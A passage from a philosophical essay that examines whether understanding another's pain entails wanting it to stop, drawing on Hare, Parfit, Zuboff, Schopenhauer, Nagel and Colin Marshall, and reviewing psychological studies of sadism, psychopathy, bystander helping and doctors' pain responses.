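A defender of Vendler could reply that self-concern is concern for the transcendental "I". Another essay in Williams's book, "The Self and the Future", describes a case that might seem to support this. A machine transfers A's memories and character to B's body, and B's to A's. Beforehand, the experimenter announces that he will give $100,000 to one of the two resulting people and torture the other. He asks A and B each to choose, on selfish grounds, who should get which. It seems sensible for A to choose the money for the person with B's body, who will remember being A. So people can apparently care selfishly about someone who will have a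 different body.

But A cares about that person because that person will have A's memories and character. When the carpenter imagines being Ruth, he imagines her body with her memories and character, and none of his own. The machine therefore gives no reason to expect him to feel any self-concern about her. Someone who said he should feel it because the same empty frame could hold her experiences would have to explain why anyone should care about an empty frame.

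Wirling (2014) offers a different account of imagining oneself to be someone else, in which the imaginer keeps his own perspective alongside the other person's. This may describe the experience better than a complete switch does, and it would let the carpenter keep both his own wish and Ruth's in mind. But a novelist can keep a dozen characters' wishes in mind without sharing them. The carpenter has a conflict of his own only if he wants what Ruth wants, rather than just being aware that she wants it.

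### If the line between persons matters less

Rabinowicz's dilemma assumes that it matters a great deal whether a future or imagined sufferer is oneself. Derek Parfit denied this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). On his view, called reductionism, a person's existence just consists in the existence of a body and brain and a series of connected physical and mental events. There is no further fact about who someone is. Parfit imagined surgeons transplanting each half of a man's brain into a different body, so that two people wake up with his memories and character. They can't both be him, since they are two people. Yet his relation to each of them contains everything he would have wanted from ordinary survival. Parfit concluded that what matters is psychological connection, through things such as memories, intentions and character, rather than identity. These connections can be stronger or weaker.

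Parfit found that accepting this view made him less concerned about his own future and more concerned about other people. But the view does not require greater concern for others. The commander has many psychological connections with himself tomorrow, fewer with himself in thirty years, and almost none with the prisoner. If he makes his concern proportional to these connections, he will care less about his old age and no more about the prisoner than before.

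Reductionism would also fit poorly with Hare's argument. He wanted a prudent person to give future preferences full weight, whereas Parfit thought that we may rationally care less about our distant future if we are only weakly connected to our future selves. This weaker self-concern is a poorer basis for conditional reflection. Parfit's view is more useful to Hare later, when the carpenter adds up everybody's preferences. Critics of utilitarianism often object that this treats separate people as one. Parfit replied that the objection loses some force if the separateness of persons is a less deep fact than we suppose. That reply helps only if the carpenter already cares about Ruth and Sam.

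Arnold Zuboff (1990) claims that there is only one person in all conscious life. He thinks an experience is mine because it is immediate for whoever is having it, and every experience is immediate in this way. He compares ordinary people to a patient whose brain has been divided by surgery. He thinks the patient has two unconnected fields of awareness at once, and each falsely seems to be the whole of the patient's experience. On this view, the carpenter and Ruth would be making the same mistake if they thought they were two people. *I Am You* also defends the thesis that we are all the same person, and cites versions of it in the Upanishads and in the work of the physicist Erwin Schrödinger.

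One of Zuboff's arguments is statistical. On the ordinary view, I exist only because of an immensely improbable series of conceptions, but on his view I was bound to exist if anyone was conscious at all. The usual reply is that a lottery winner was also very unlikely to win, but somebody had to, and winning gives him no reason to think he held every ticket. Zuboff would say that this comparison assumes there are many players, which he denies.

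If Zuboff is right, Rabinowicz's dilemma disappears, because Ruth's migraine is happening to the carpenter, in the actual world, this afternoon. Ordinary prudence gives him a reason to turn the machine off, and he doesn't need to suppose anything about a hypothetical case. But the view is hard to believe, and it has other serious problems. Making Ruth suffer to benefit the carpenter would be no more unfair than someone enduring an hour at the dentist for the sake of his own teeth. The preference would also no longer come from knowledge of suffering. A commander could know exactly what the prisoner's day is like and remain unmoved because he didn't know of Zuboff's view or didn't accept it.

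A carpenter convinced by Zuboff might still leave the machine on. He could accept that Ruth's migraine is his in Zuboff's sense, but say that he has no headache where he is standing and has only ever cared about experiences connected with the ones he is having now. We could answer that a migraine is just as bad on the other side of the wall, but that would be true even if he and Ruth were different people.

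## Compassion as an accurate way of experiencing another's pain

Hare's argument requires the carpenter to suppose that he is Ruth. Some philosophers have tried to avoid that supposition. They think that if he experienced Ruth's migraine as it really is, he would be averse to it, because aversion is part of experiencing a pain accurately. His aversion would be to her actual migraine this afternoon, so it would conflict directly with his wish to run the machine, and the No-Conflict Problem would not arise. All this would hold even if he were an amoralist.

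### Schopenhauer and Nagel

The German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer defended an early version of this idea in his prize essay on the basis of morals, published in 1841. He thought that only actions done from compassion have moral worth, and that compassion is a kind of insight. He believed that separate individuals are mere appearance, and that a compassionate person recognises "his own true essence" in someone else. This sounds like Zuboff's view that there is only one person, although Schopenhauer also wrote that in compassion "we feel his pain as his", without imagining that it is ours.

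These claims are hard to combine, because if all individuals are really one, it is unclear in what sense the pain belongs to the other person. Marshall, in *Schopenhauer on the Content of Compassion* (2021), answers that for Schopenhauer the compassionate person makes less of a distinction between people than others do, but still makes some. He is replying to Sandra Shapshay, who reads Schopenhauer as saying that compassion shows us the inherent value of other beings. On her reading, this insight doesn't depend on everything being one.

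Schopenhauer's remarks on vice complicate the idea that kind people see others more accurately. He said an egoist can treat other people as "masks, lacking reality", but he considered malice worse than egoism. Marshall points out that a malicious person wants others to suffer inwardly, and so must regard them as fully real. A torturer can therefore be right about something an egoist gets wrong, and compassion must involve a further insight that the torturer lacks.

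The American philosopher Thomas Nagel came to a related view without claiming that people are really one. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), he imagined lying in a hospital burns ward, wanting something for the pain, when the patient in the next bed said he hoped they would both get morphine. If pain gave a reason only to the person who has it, Nagel could understand why the man wanted morphine for himself but not why he wanted Nagel to have any. Nagel thought pain seems bad whoever has it. He added that a creature could want its pain to stop without knowing that it was one individual among others.

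Nagel's conclusion is about reasons, so someone could accept it without feeling anything for the person in pain. In *Compassionate Moral Realism* (2018), Colin Marshall, a philosopher at the University of Washington, makes a claim about experience instead. He argues that people who feel no aversion to another's pain fail to perceive part of what is there.

### Being in touch

Marshall's book begins with an accident on the New York subway. He was pushing his way out of a crowded carriage when the doors closed around his neck and did not reopen. Some people stared, but others pulled at the doors or shouted for the conductor. Marshall desperately wanted to get out, and the people who helped him wanted the same thing. A sadist enjoying the scene would not have wanted this. Marshall concludes that the helpers' reaction matched reality, unlike the sadist's.

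The idea of a reaction that matches reality comes from John Locke, who thought our ideas of shape resemble the shapes of things, but our ideas of colour resemble nothing in the things we see. Marshall argued in *Lockean Empathy* (2016) that Locke could have treated pain like shape. If a child's pain causes pain in the father, his feeling resembles the feeling that caused it, whereas someone else's enjoyment of the child's pain resembles nothing in the child. Bishop Berkeley objected to Locke that an idea can resemble only another idea, and so cannot resemble the shape of a physical object. This objection doesn't apply to Marshall's argument, because the child's pain is itself in a mind.

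A father's distress is not much like a broken arm. Marshall replies that Locke counted our ideas of shape as resembling their objects even though those ideas aren't exact copies either, since they depend on where we stand and leave out fine detail.

The book develops this into a notion of being in touch with a property. Lerner quotes the definition in a 2019 review, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Compassionate Moral Realism*. In slightly simpler words, a person is in touch with a property of an object if:

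1. the object really has the property; and
2. the person has a representation that presents the object in experience, as perception does, and reveals the property.

A variation on the story of Mary, the colour scientist, shows why a single representation must both be directed at an object and capture what its quality is like. Suppose Mary can see no colours beyond the tip of her nose, which is exactly the same red as a nearby rose. When she faces the rose, it looks colourless, but she sees red on her nose. She is looking at the rose and knows what its red looks like, but she is not in touch with the redness *of the rose*.

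Marshall argues that being in touch is worth having by imagining a blind woman, Leila, in two situations. In one, she knows all about the layout of a studio and can imagine it accurately. In the other, she has learned to echolocate, and her experience of the studio is something like seeing it. Marshall would rather be in the second situation, and thinks no amount of other knowledge makes up for lacking that experience. Lerner doubts that everyone would share this preference, and asks what would explain it. Perhaps people can think about some properties only while experiencing them, as Jefferson believes about feelings. But many philosophers who accept this kind of thinking say we can also think about a pain in another way once it has gone.

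Marshall does not claim that people who lack compassion are ignorant of any facts, and he allows that a cold sociopath might have enough moral knowledge to pass any exam. So a camp commander might know everything there is to know about a prisoner's day on the railway and still not be in touch with the man's suffering. Marshall also uses "compassion" in an unusual way, to mean a feeling that matches one someone else actually has. Someone who feels sorry for a hallucinated victim is not compassionate in this sense, however kind she may be.

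### The wombat in the trap

In the book's central example, Rahman and Rupert come across a wombat struggling to free its leg from a steel trap. The sight pains Rahman and makes him want to help, while Rupert steps back and watches with cool curiosity. Rupert sees the animal as clearly as Rahman does, and may know more about wombats. But Marshall thinks Rupert isn't in touch with the wombat's pain, because nothing in Rupert's experience resembles it.

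Marshall explains the resemblance by describing pain as a command, an idea he takes from recent theories of pain. On this account, a pain in the foot is a command to end the state the foot is in. Marshall words the wombat's pain as "Hey you, change this state in your foot!" and Rahman's as "Hey you, change that state in that foot!" The commands have different addressees but concern the same state in the wombat's foot. Rupert's experience contains no command about that state. Marshall doesn't insist that this is the ultimate nature of pain, but he thinks it captures what an unmoved observer leaves out.

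If he is right, aversion is part of experiencing another's pain accurately, not a reaction that kind people add. The account also gives a sensible result for the lobotomy patients who felt pain but did not mind it, because if their pain contained no command, a calm observer would not be failing to represent one.

Rupert is an easy case because he feels nothing. Marshall also considers two people who feel bad when they see the wombat but don't want to help it.

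Ruphurt feels excruciating pain in his own leg, exactly as if it were caught in the trap, although he knows it isn't. Marshall concedes that in some respects Ruphurt's pain is more like the wombat's than Rahman's feeling is. But Ruphurt is in the same position as Mary with her red nose, because his experience reveals what pain is like as a feature of his own leg, not of the wombat.

The other is someone who finds the sight distressing and wants to look away. On the command reading, his feeling is something like "Get this sight away from me!" He can obey by turning his head, which changes nothing in the wombat's foot. This is personal distress, and it has a different aim from the wombat's pain. It is probably common among people in the commander's position. A commander who never visits the railway because he can't bear to see it feels something about the prisoners' suffering, but what he wants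 is to avoid seeing it.

Marshall builds a moral theory on this account, with the principle that something is objectively bad if anyone in touch with it would be averse to it. Blanchard (2021), in *Colin Marshall, Compassionate Moral Realism*, uses raw kale to explain what "objective" means here. Nothing about kale makes it more accurate to find it delicious than to find it disgusting. But if the kale is at room temperature, anyone who thinks it is hotter than the room is wrong. Marshall thinks pain is like temperature in this respect, because the pain itself determines which reaction is accurate.

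### Whose relief?

Whether Rahman's desire matches the wombat's depends on what counts as wanting the same thing. Kant mocked a pledge that King Francis I of France supposedly made to Emperor Charles V, that he wanted whatever Charles wanted. Each wanted Milan for himself, so in one sense their desires were exactly alike. In another sense, Francis would have wanted what Charles wanted only if he had wanted Charles to have Milan.

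The wombat wants relief for itself. Ruphurt also wants relief for himself, so his desire is like the wombat's in the way that Francis's was like Charles's. Rahman wants relief for the wombat, and Marshall has to say that Rahman's desire is the accurate one. Atiq raises this difficulty about the person who looks away. She is averse to her own distress, as the sufferer is to his, so in that respect she represents the sufferer's aversion correctly.

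Lerner makes a similar objection by considering commands. Commands are neither true nor false, so it is odd to say that someone gets reality right by having one. According to Lerner, Marshall accepts that a command can be assessed for truth only as part of a statement, such as one about what you must do to heed the demands of the wombat's pain. But if Rahman needs a belief to connect his feeling with the wombat, Ruphurt can also believe that, from the wombat's point of view, it feels *like this*. Ruphurt would then be in touch with the wombat's pain, perhaps more fully than Rahman, without wanting to help.

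Marshall could return to resemblance and answer that a feeling, like a portrait, can be a good or bad likeness without being true or false. Rahman would then need no extra belief. It would still be unclear which likeness matters, since Rahman's feeling is about the right leg but matches the pain poorly, while Ruphurt's matches it closely but is about the wrong leg. Marshall has a strong case if the question is who *perceives* the wombat's pain. Telling Mary that the rose is the colour of her nose would not make her see its redness. But Hare's first premise was about knowing what it is like to be the sufferer, and Ruphurt seems to know that better than anyone else in the story.

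If two people shared a single pain, neither kind of match could occur without the other. *I Feel Your Pain* (Atiq and Duncan, 2024) distinguishes several meanings of the title phrase. Two people might share one pain, wholly or in part, or they might have separate pains of wholly or partly the same kind. A person in pain wants *this* to stop. If the carpenter and Ruth shared a single migraine, his wish that this stop would also be a wish for hers to stop. If he only has a migraine like hers, he can get what he wants by taking an aspirin, even if hers continues.

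Atiq's argument about direct acquaintance with another's suffering depends on a single shared pain of this kind. He argues that nothing in the feel of a headache marks it as belonging to a particular person. So if the carpenter were directly aware of Ruth's pain and of her aversion to it, he would experience the aversion as his own, and would therefore be averse to her pain. If he then tried to end it, he need not be acting selfishly, because, like Nagel's creature with no idea of itself, he would want the pain to stop without thinking about whose it was.

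The conjoined twins Krista and Tatiana may come close to sharing pain. A band of tissue joins one twin's thalamus to the other's. After a fall while sledging, Krista reported that she had felt her sister's pain but that it hadn't hurt her. This sounds like awareness of pain without aversion to it, but their mother said that both girls cried, and Krista agreed that she was crying because her sister was hurt. Atiq suggests that Krista may have felt a milder pain, or that the connection may not transmit all of the feeling, but he isn't sure what to make of the case. Even if Krista felt her sister's pain without minding it, this would not refute his argument, which is about someone who also shares the aversion. That condition makes his conclusion easier to defend but less surprising, since anyone who shares Ruth's aversion already has one.

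Real people have only a feeling that resembles the other person's, and can get rid of it without helping. Suppose Ruth's migraine distresses the carpenter, and he could take a pill to stop empathizing with her. Atiq thinks taking it would show the same weakness as believing a comfortable falsehood. If the carpenter turns off the machine instead, he makes the truth easier to bear without hiding from it, which Atiq calls intellectual courage. This is a good criticism of a squeamish carpenter, but an indifferent one feels no distress, so he has nothing to hide from.

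### Feeling, acting and caring

Marshall's claim that only compassionate people are in touch with others' pain applies to what he calls well-functioning agents. These are people whose feelings influence their actions in proportion to how intense those feelings are. He needs the restriction because someone could be pained by a wombat's suffering and do nothing.

Lerner asks why anyone should want to be well-functioning. In one thought experiment, a drug called the Intention-Stopper lets people feel compassion but prevents them from acting on it. If Rahman took it before his walk, he would be in touch with the wombat's pain without the trouble of helping. Before taking it, he may have no desire that the drug would frustrate, so Marshall would need a reason against taking it that doesn't depend on what Rahman already wants. Lerner says most philosophers doubt there is such a reason to keep one's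 feelings and actions in line.

The drug also separates aversion from preference in Hare's sense, since a man who has taken it feels the aversion but isn't disposed to choose accordingly. Even a well-functioning Rahman might leave the wombat in the trap if his fear of a bite were stronger than his compassion. Being in touch with suffering would give him some motive to end it, but not necessarily his strongest.

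Situations with several sufferers are more complicated. Marshall uses the term "long-range compassion" for the capacity to match many feelings at once, including past and future ones. For example, he says that someone who is aware of two headaches and prefers to relieve the worse one is better in touch with the pair. A person may not be able to feel all these feelings at full strength, but Marshall thinks scaled-down versions can still put them in touch with the originals if the proportions are right.

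Suppose the carpenter feels Ruth's and Sam's wishes for quiet at a tenth of their strengths, 0.3 and 0.2. The proportion between them is right, but he still feels his own wish to run the machine at its full strength of 4, so the machine stays on unless he scales that wish down too. Lerner finds it hard to imagine someone who matched the feelings of many people at many times, and Marshall accepts that in complicated enough situations no human could be in touch with everyone affected. Lerner also doubts that ordinary compassion fits the theory, because in several studies the feelings that led people to help were slightly pleasant.

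Rupert might admit that he is missing something and not mind. Marshall concedes that his argument won't move someone who doesn't care about being in touch with others. He compares it with the argument that morality makes people happy, which wouldn't move someone who didn't care about happiness. The concession doesn't affect the claim that anyone who is in touch with a pain is averse to it, but it does mean that Rupert and the commander may have no motive to get in touch with another's pain.

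Blanchard sees a deeper problem. A faculty that made him acutely aware of the number of blades of grass on his lawn would put him in better contact with reality, but he would have little reason to want it. Being in touch with suffering seems much more worthwhile, and Blanchard suspects this is because suffering matters morally. If so, Marshall can't use the value of being in touch to explain why anyone should care about morality. Marshall has the partial reply that other creatures' pains, pleasures and desires may be the only things we can be in touch with, if Berkeley was right about shapes. Being in touch would then be rare, but its rarity wouldn't make Rupert want it. Blanchard admits that he has no better explanation of why we should be moral.

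### How empathy could lead to helping

Jefferson asks why empathy should ever lead to genuinely altruistic help. Empathizing with a distressed friend means feeling distress, and the obvious response to one's own distress is to get away from its cause. Psychologists' experiments address the separate question of when people help and when they leave.

The philosopher Heidi Maibom counts a feeling as empathy only if the person feels it *for* the other, which excludes personal distress. But this definition doesn't explain how a person's distress comes to be felt for a friend.

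Sympathy would explain wanting another's suffering to stop better than empathy does. Jefferson defines sympathy as feeling sad, concerned or distressed for someone because one thinks that person is in need. It differs from empathy, and the two can conflict. In an example from Jesse Prinz, a drug addict is euphoric after another hit. Empathy might make an observer share her joy, while concern makes the observer worry about her. The example also shows that sharing someone's present feeling is not enough to make one want what is good for them. Marshall would say that long-range compassion also takes into account what the addict will feel later.

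Jefferson's own answer is that empathy shows people what another's suffering is like, and so how bad it is for the person suffering. He argues that this tells them how strong one of their reasons to help is. The sister of the man with the kidney stone can learn from a doctor that her brother is in pain, and so that she has a reason to help him. When she feels something like his pain, she learns how strong that reason is. If she then goes to find a nurse, she is responding to that reason, not trying to relieve the ache in her own side. The ache is only her evidence of how strong the reason is, and she could go on helping him after it faded.

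This account avoids Marshall's problem with Ruphurt, who can learn how bad the wombat's pain is from a pain in his own leg. Critics complain that empathy works like a spotlight, making people care too much about one person and forget everyone else. The sister, for example, might not think about the patient in the next bed, who is worse off. But on Jefferson's account, empathy doesn't settle what anyone should do. It shows the sister how strong one reason is, and she still has to weigh that reason against others when she deliberates.

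But people can recognise a reason without being moved by it. A severely depressed person may see that he has excellent reasons to get out of bed and feel no inclination to. The sister loves her brother, so she is likely to act on what she learns. A commander who empathised with a prisoner for a minute might learn the same thing about his own reasons and still send the man out.

Some philosophers think that a rational person who recognises a reason must be moved by it to some degree. If they are right, the commander is irrational, as Rabinowicz suggested an indifferent man might be. On the Humean view, he will act on the reason only if he has a suitable desire, such as a wish to spare people pain. Many Humeans also think that a person's reasons depend on his desires. A commander who cared nothing for the prisoner might then have no reason to help him, so he could not discover one through empathy.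 He would still feel distress, but it might only give him a reason to stop thinking about the railway.

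## People who grasp suffering and do not want it to stop

Philosophers can give an imaginary commander or carpenter any mixture of knowledge and preferences. Psychologists can help establish whether real people ever grasp suffering without wanting it to stop. They have studied people who enjoy cruelty, offenders with psychopathic traits, bystanders and doctors.

These cases challenge different claims. Cruelty most obviously contradicts the claim that anyone who grasps suffering must want the actual sufferer's pain to stop. Hare never derived that claim from knowledge alone, but Marshall comes close to it when he says that anyone in touch with a pain is averse to it.

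### What a cruel person has to know

The German philosopher Max Scheler thought that cruelty requires some grasp of the victim's pain. In *The Nature of Sympathy*, first published in 1913, he distinguished sensing what another person feels from fellow-feeling. A novelist has to sense a character's grief but need not feel sorrow at it, which would be fellow-feeling. In Scheler's view, a cruel person senses his victim's pain without fellow-feeling and takes more pleasure as he senses the pain growing. A brutal person also senses the pain but disregards it. Someone who mistook a human being for a log could therefore treat him roughly without being brutal.

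Scheler's cruel man is a harder case for the argument than Rupert, who watched the trapped wombat with cool curiosity and may not have fully grasped its suffering. The cruel man enjoys that his victim hates what is happening, and would be disappointed to learn that the victim was a masochist. He must therefore represent the victim's preference that it stop, as well as the sensation.

A torturer may not have to represent his victim's suffering very fully. He would enjoy himself just as much if a good actor deceived him, so he needs only to believe that his victim is in agony, which he can tell from the screams. Forming that belief takes only predictive representation. Scheler thought that people can sense the quality of a feeling without having a similar feeling. If Jefferson is right that this is impossible, either the torturer doesn't know what the pain is like or he feels a little of it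 and enjoys himself anyway. Marshall could accept the second possibility and say that the torturer is averse to the pain but that his pleasure in it outweighs his aversion.

Hare's principle concerns only what the observer prefers for the hypothetical case in which he is the victim, so a sadist who would want relief in his victim's place is not a counterexample. He can prefer that the suffering stop if he is ever the victim and still carry on, because he isn't the victim now. He doesn't confirm the principle either, since he may only be predicting what he would want in that position. Refuting Hare would require a sadist who knew exactly what his victim was going through and had no preference at all against it for the case where he was the victim. Even a fanatic who would accept the torture himself might have that preference and override it.

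### Bugs and white noise

Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013), in *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, looked for milder cruelty among psychology students. In their first experiment, 71 students chose between four unpleasant jobs: killing bugs, helping to kill them, cleaning dirty toilets and enduring ice water. The killers had to drop live pill bugs named Muffin, Ike and Tootsie into a modified coffee grinder, which made a crunching sound. (A hidden barrier kept the bugs away from the blades.)

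Just over a quarter of the students chose to kill. Students who scored higher on a questionnaire about enjoying hurting others were more likely to choose this job, but the link was statistically significant only when the researchers controlled for sex and fear of bugs. Among the high scorers, those who killed reported more pleasure afterwards than those who didn't.

In the second experiment, another 71 students played a reaction-time game against an opponent they believed was in another room. The winner of each round could blast the loser with white noise, but the opponent always chose not to. More sadistic students sent stronger blasts, with a correlation of 0.57. In a separate condition, students had to count letters in nonsense text before they could send a blast, and the more sadistic ones did this more often. They worked to hurt someone who had never blasted them, with no other reward.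 But only 39 students were in this condition, and the result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.08) after the researchers controlled for psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism.

Buckels and colleagues did not measure how well the students understood their victims' feelings. It is also unclear how much a pill bug can suffer, and a few seconds of loud noise is unpleasant but not agonising. On questionnaires, more sadistic students reported being somewhat less inclined to take other people's perspectives (a correlation of −0.24) and feeling much less concern for others (−0.56). If these self-reports were accurate, they differed from other students more in how much they cared than in how much they understood.

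*Sadism and Aggressive Behavior* (David Chester and colleagues, 2019) came closer to testing Scheler's claim, in eight studies with 2,255 participants. More sadistic people took more pleasure in aggression, but this depended on their believing that the target had suffered. They also felt worse afterwards. A defender of Marshall might take this as evidence that they had been averse to the target's pain, though it could just be the pleasure wearing off.

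Some evidence suggests that a poor grasp of suffering contributes to cruelty. According to *Sadism and Personality Disorders*, a 2023 review, people who felt more similar to bugs killed fewer of them, and people were less aggressive towards someone after learning that they shared a birthday or first name. Hume would have expected this, since he thought resemblance makes our ideas of other people's feelings livelier. But learning that someone shares my birthday may make me care more about him without teaching me anything about how much a blast of noise hurts him.

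A lack of empathy doesn't seem to be the whole explanation either. In *Disentangling Counter‐Empathy* (2025), participants who scored higher on a measure of affective sadism reacted more positively to descriptions of emotional harm and were more willing to inflict it. Both results held after the researchers controlled for empathy.

### Pain that seems deserved

People who are not sadistic can also be unmoved by someone's pain if they think that person has behaved badly. In *Empathic neural responses are modulated by the perceived fairness of others*, Singer, Seymour and colleagues (2006) had volunteers play an economic game with two actors, one who played fairly and one who played unfairly. They then scanned the volunteers' brains while the actors received painful electric shocks. In *Brain scans reveal revenge is sweet for men but not women*, Jarrett (2006) reports a sample of 16 men and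 16 women.

Both sexes showed activity in pain-related regions when the fair player was in pain. When the unfair player was in pain, this activity was only slightly lower in women but much lower in men. The men also showed more activity in a region associated with reward, and this reward-related activity was greater in those who said they wanted revenge more. In a press release carried by Newswise, the researchers said they would need larger studies to confirm the difference between the sexes, because the experiment's physical threat might have suited men better than a psychological or financial one.

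The male volunteers are a possible counterexample to the claim that people who grasp suffering directly want it to stop. They responded less to the unfair player's pain than to the fair player's, though they had no reason to think the shocks hurt him less. They may have represented his pain less fully, or they may have represented it just as fully and cared less about it. We can't tell which from the brain scans, and the volunteers had no opportunity to stop the shocks.

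The defender can also say that the men wanted the pain to stop but wanted justice more, like the judge who believes in hard labour. People can want justice without holding a personal grudge, and *Beyond revenge* (2011) describes activity in reward regions when people punished someone for violating a norm at a third party's expense. But the men's desire for revenge in Singer's experiment suggests that at least some of them wanted the unfair player to suffer. A fine might have satisfied their sense of justice but not that wish.

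### Psychopathy

Psychopathy is a pattern of callousness, manipulation, impulsiveness and antisocial behaviour. Researchers usually assess it in offenders with a checklist devised by the Canadian psychologist Robert Hare (not the philosopher). An interviewer scores the offender from 0 to 40, and 30 is a common threshold for psychopathy.

Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013) showed 18 offenders with psychopathy and a control group films of one hand touching another in a loving, painful, rejecting or neutral way. The participants first watched the films as they would any film, then again while trying to feel what the people in them felt. Finally, the researchers touched the participants' own hands in similar ways to find out which brain regions responded when the participants had the experience themselves.

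When the offenders simply watched, these regions responded less than in the control group, but most of the difference disappeared when the offenders tried to empathize. According to The Scientist's *Getting psychopaths to empathize*, Christian Keysers, who worked on the study, told BBC News that psychopathic offenders have empathy with "a switch to turn it on and off", and that their empathy seems to be off by default. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* rightly calls interpretations of this kind somewhat speculative, because the evidence is purely neural.

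*Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* (Shane and Groat, 2018) found a similar pattern in 67 offenders who looked at unpleasant pictures, such as burn victims and snakes. The 15 with the highest psychopathy scores showed weaker responses when they just looked. When asked to increase their emotional reaction, they showed responses statistically indistinguishable from those of low scorers who were just looking. Because the researchers asked them to intensify their own emotions rather than share another person's, it is more likely that they felt something, but less clear that they felt it for the people in the pictures.

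A larger study complicates the idea of a switch. In *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013) scanned 121 male prisoners, 37 of whom scored at least 30 on the checklist. The researchers showed the men pictures of everyday injuries, such as a finger caught in a door, and asked them to imagine the injury happening sometimes to themselves and sometimes to someone else.

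When they imagined themselves in pain, the high scorers had, if anything, stronger responses than the low scorers in regions linked to pain and distress. When they imagined someone else in pain, their responses there were weaker, despite the instruction. They also showed more activity in the ventral striatum, which is involved in reward. Decety and colleagues suggest that these men might find others' distress pleasurable. The evidence for this is thin, since the ventral striatum is active in many situations, its activity correlated only weakly (0.21) with the interpersonal and emotional traits of psychopathy, and the men did not report any such pleasure.

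The first of these results is encouraging for Hare, because a high scorer who reacts strongly when he imagines his own finger in the door seems averse to something hypothetical. But he was imagining his own finger, with his own tolerance of pain. Hare needs him to imagine being the other person, and neither instruction asked for that. In 1997, C. Daniel Batson and colleagues found that imagining how another person feels tends to produce concern, whereas imagining how you would feel in that person's place produces both concern and personal distress. So even an exercise close to Hare's may make people want relief for themselves.

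### Do psychopathic people understand less?

People with psychopathy are not counterexamples to the argument if they are bad at representing suffering. *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance*, a meta-analysis of 42 studies with 7,463 participants, supports this reply. It found that people with more psychopathic traits did worse on tests of working out what others think and feel. Higher pain tolerance may also make them worse at representing suffering. *A systematic review investigating a tolerance for pain and empathy* (Alshukri, Blinkhorn and colleagues, 2024) covers eight studies of the general population, with 573 participants. People with more psychopathic traits tended to tolerate more pressure and stronger electric shocks, though not more cold. Someone who minds pain less may underestimate how much others mind it if he imagines himself in their circumstances without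 allowing for the difference.

However, a 2025 review by Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen and colleagues concluded that there is little evidence that people with psychopathy have a different capacity for empathy. The review, summarised in Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?*, covered 66 empathy studies with 5,711 participants assessed on versions of the checklist. Of 1,672 reported effects, 89% were not statistically significant. The other 11% is more than chance would produce, and small studies can easily miss a real difference. But if a large deficit existed, the studies with more statistical power should have found it more often, and they found it less often.

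The disagreement may be partly about what counts as empathy. *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits* (2026) found no significant link between psychopathic traits and performance on a test of recognising others' feelings (a correlation of −0.04), but a clear negative link with sharing those feelings (−0.35). People with more of these traits still described themselves as worse at understanding others, so researchers who relied on questionnaires might have concluded that these people understood less, when they may just have been less interested. According to *Rational, emotional, or both?*, people with psychopathic traits do about as well as others when a task explicitly requires them to take someone's perspective, and considerably worse when it doesn't.

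Brain imaging has not settled the question. *Psychopathic traits modulate functional connectivity during pain perception and perspective-taking* (2022) reports that, among female prisoners who saw others in pain, psychopathy was linked to how brain regions worked together but not, overall, to how strongly they responded. In *The modulation of somatosensory resonance by psychopathic traits and empathy*, students with more psychopathic traits had stronger bodily responses to others' pain but reported less concern. It is also unclear what such responses represent. *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain* (2025) describes shared networks for felt and observed pain, but *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary* (Li, Racey and colleagues, 2025) calls the evidence for shared resources inconsistent. Some of the regions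 respond to almost anything that grabs a person's attention.

Many people with psychopathic traits can probably predict what others feel roughly as well as anyone else when they try, but they often don't try. This is strong evidence against the claim that predictive representation of suffering brings a wish for it to stop. It is weaker evidence against claims about experiential representation, because we don't know how much of another person's pain they grasp in that way.

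Few of these experiments measured what people wanted, which also matters. One exception is *Empathy and altruistic behavior in antisocial violent offenders* (Mayer, 2018), in which violent offenders and a control group watched videos designed to induce empathy, then divided money with another person. The offenders gave less overall, but the videos made both groups considerably more generous. This gives some support to the reply that callous people haven't represented suffering fully. However, the videos may have aroused concern directly, and sharing money is different from wanting someone's pain to end.

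### Helping Elaine or leaving

Ordinary bystanders can be upset by suffering and still not want it to stop for the sufferer's sake. Batson designed a series of experiments to separate concern for a victim from the wish to stop watching her suffer. One, published in 1981, had 44 female students watch "Elaine", whom they took to be another student, react badly to electric shocks. They were actually watching a recording of an actress. The experimenter then asked each student whether she would take Elaine's place for the remaining shocks.

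Half of the students could leave after watching two shocks, whether or not they helped. The others would have to watch all the remaining shocks if they refused. Batson also led half of the students in each group to think that Elaine's values and interests were like their own, expecting this to make them feel more concern for her. The table shows how many agreed to take the shocks.

| | Could leave early | Had to keep watching |
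|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed unlike them | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine seemed like them | 91% | 82% |

Each figure is for only eleven students. Most of those who thought Elaine was unlike them left if they could and helped if they couldn't. Their distress apparently gave them a reason to avoid seeing her pain, as it does for Marshall's person who looks away. Leaving would not have satisfied a wish for Elaine's pain to stop, and most of those who thought she was like them stayed to help.

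In later experiments, Batson asked people how they felt. Those who mainly felt upset or alarmed tended to leave when they easily could, while those who mainly felt sympathetic tended to help. The psychologist Robert Cialdini argued that people help those who resemble them because they see something of themselves in the other person, and that their motive therefore isn't purely altruistic. That would be odd support for Hare, who also wanted concern for others to come from concern for oneself, because his method has to work even for an Elaine who is nothing like the observer.

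Some students left, which counts against the claim that distress at another's pain brings a wish for that person's relief. It doesn't refute the claim, because they could help only by taking the shocks themselves. A student might have wanted Elaine's pain to stop, but not enough to suffer in her place. In 1983 Batson and colleagues found that even people who mainly felt sympathetic were much less willing to help if the shocks would clearly be painful. We wouldn't conclude that all of these people had stopped wanting her pain to end. A better test would have been to offer the students who left a button that stopped the shocks without harm or inconvenience to anyone. If some of them didn't press it, a defender of the claim would have to explain why.

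### Doctors and needles

Doctors and nurses routinely cause pain, often without visible distress. Yawei Cheng and colleagues (2007) compared 14 doctors who practised acupuncture with 14 people without that experience as both groups watched needles going into hands, feet and mouths. Brain regions linked to pain responded in the inexperienced group but not in the doctors, who had more activity in regions linked to self-control and thinking about other minds. The doctors also rated the needles as less painful. In 2010, Jean Decety and colleagues recorded electrical brain activity and found that ordinary people's responses to painful and painless pictures differed within about a tenth of a second, while doctors' responses did not. Experience therefore seems to change the reaction itself, so doctors may not have to suppress it each time.

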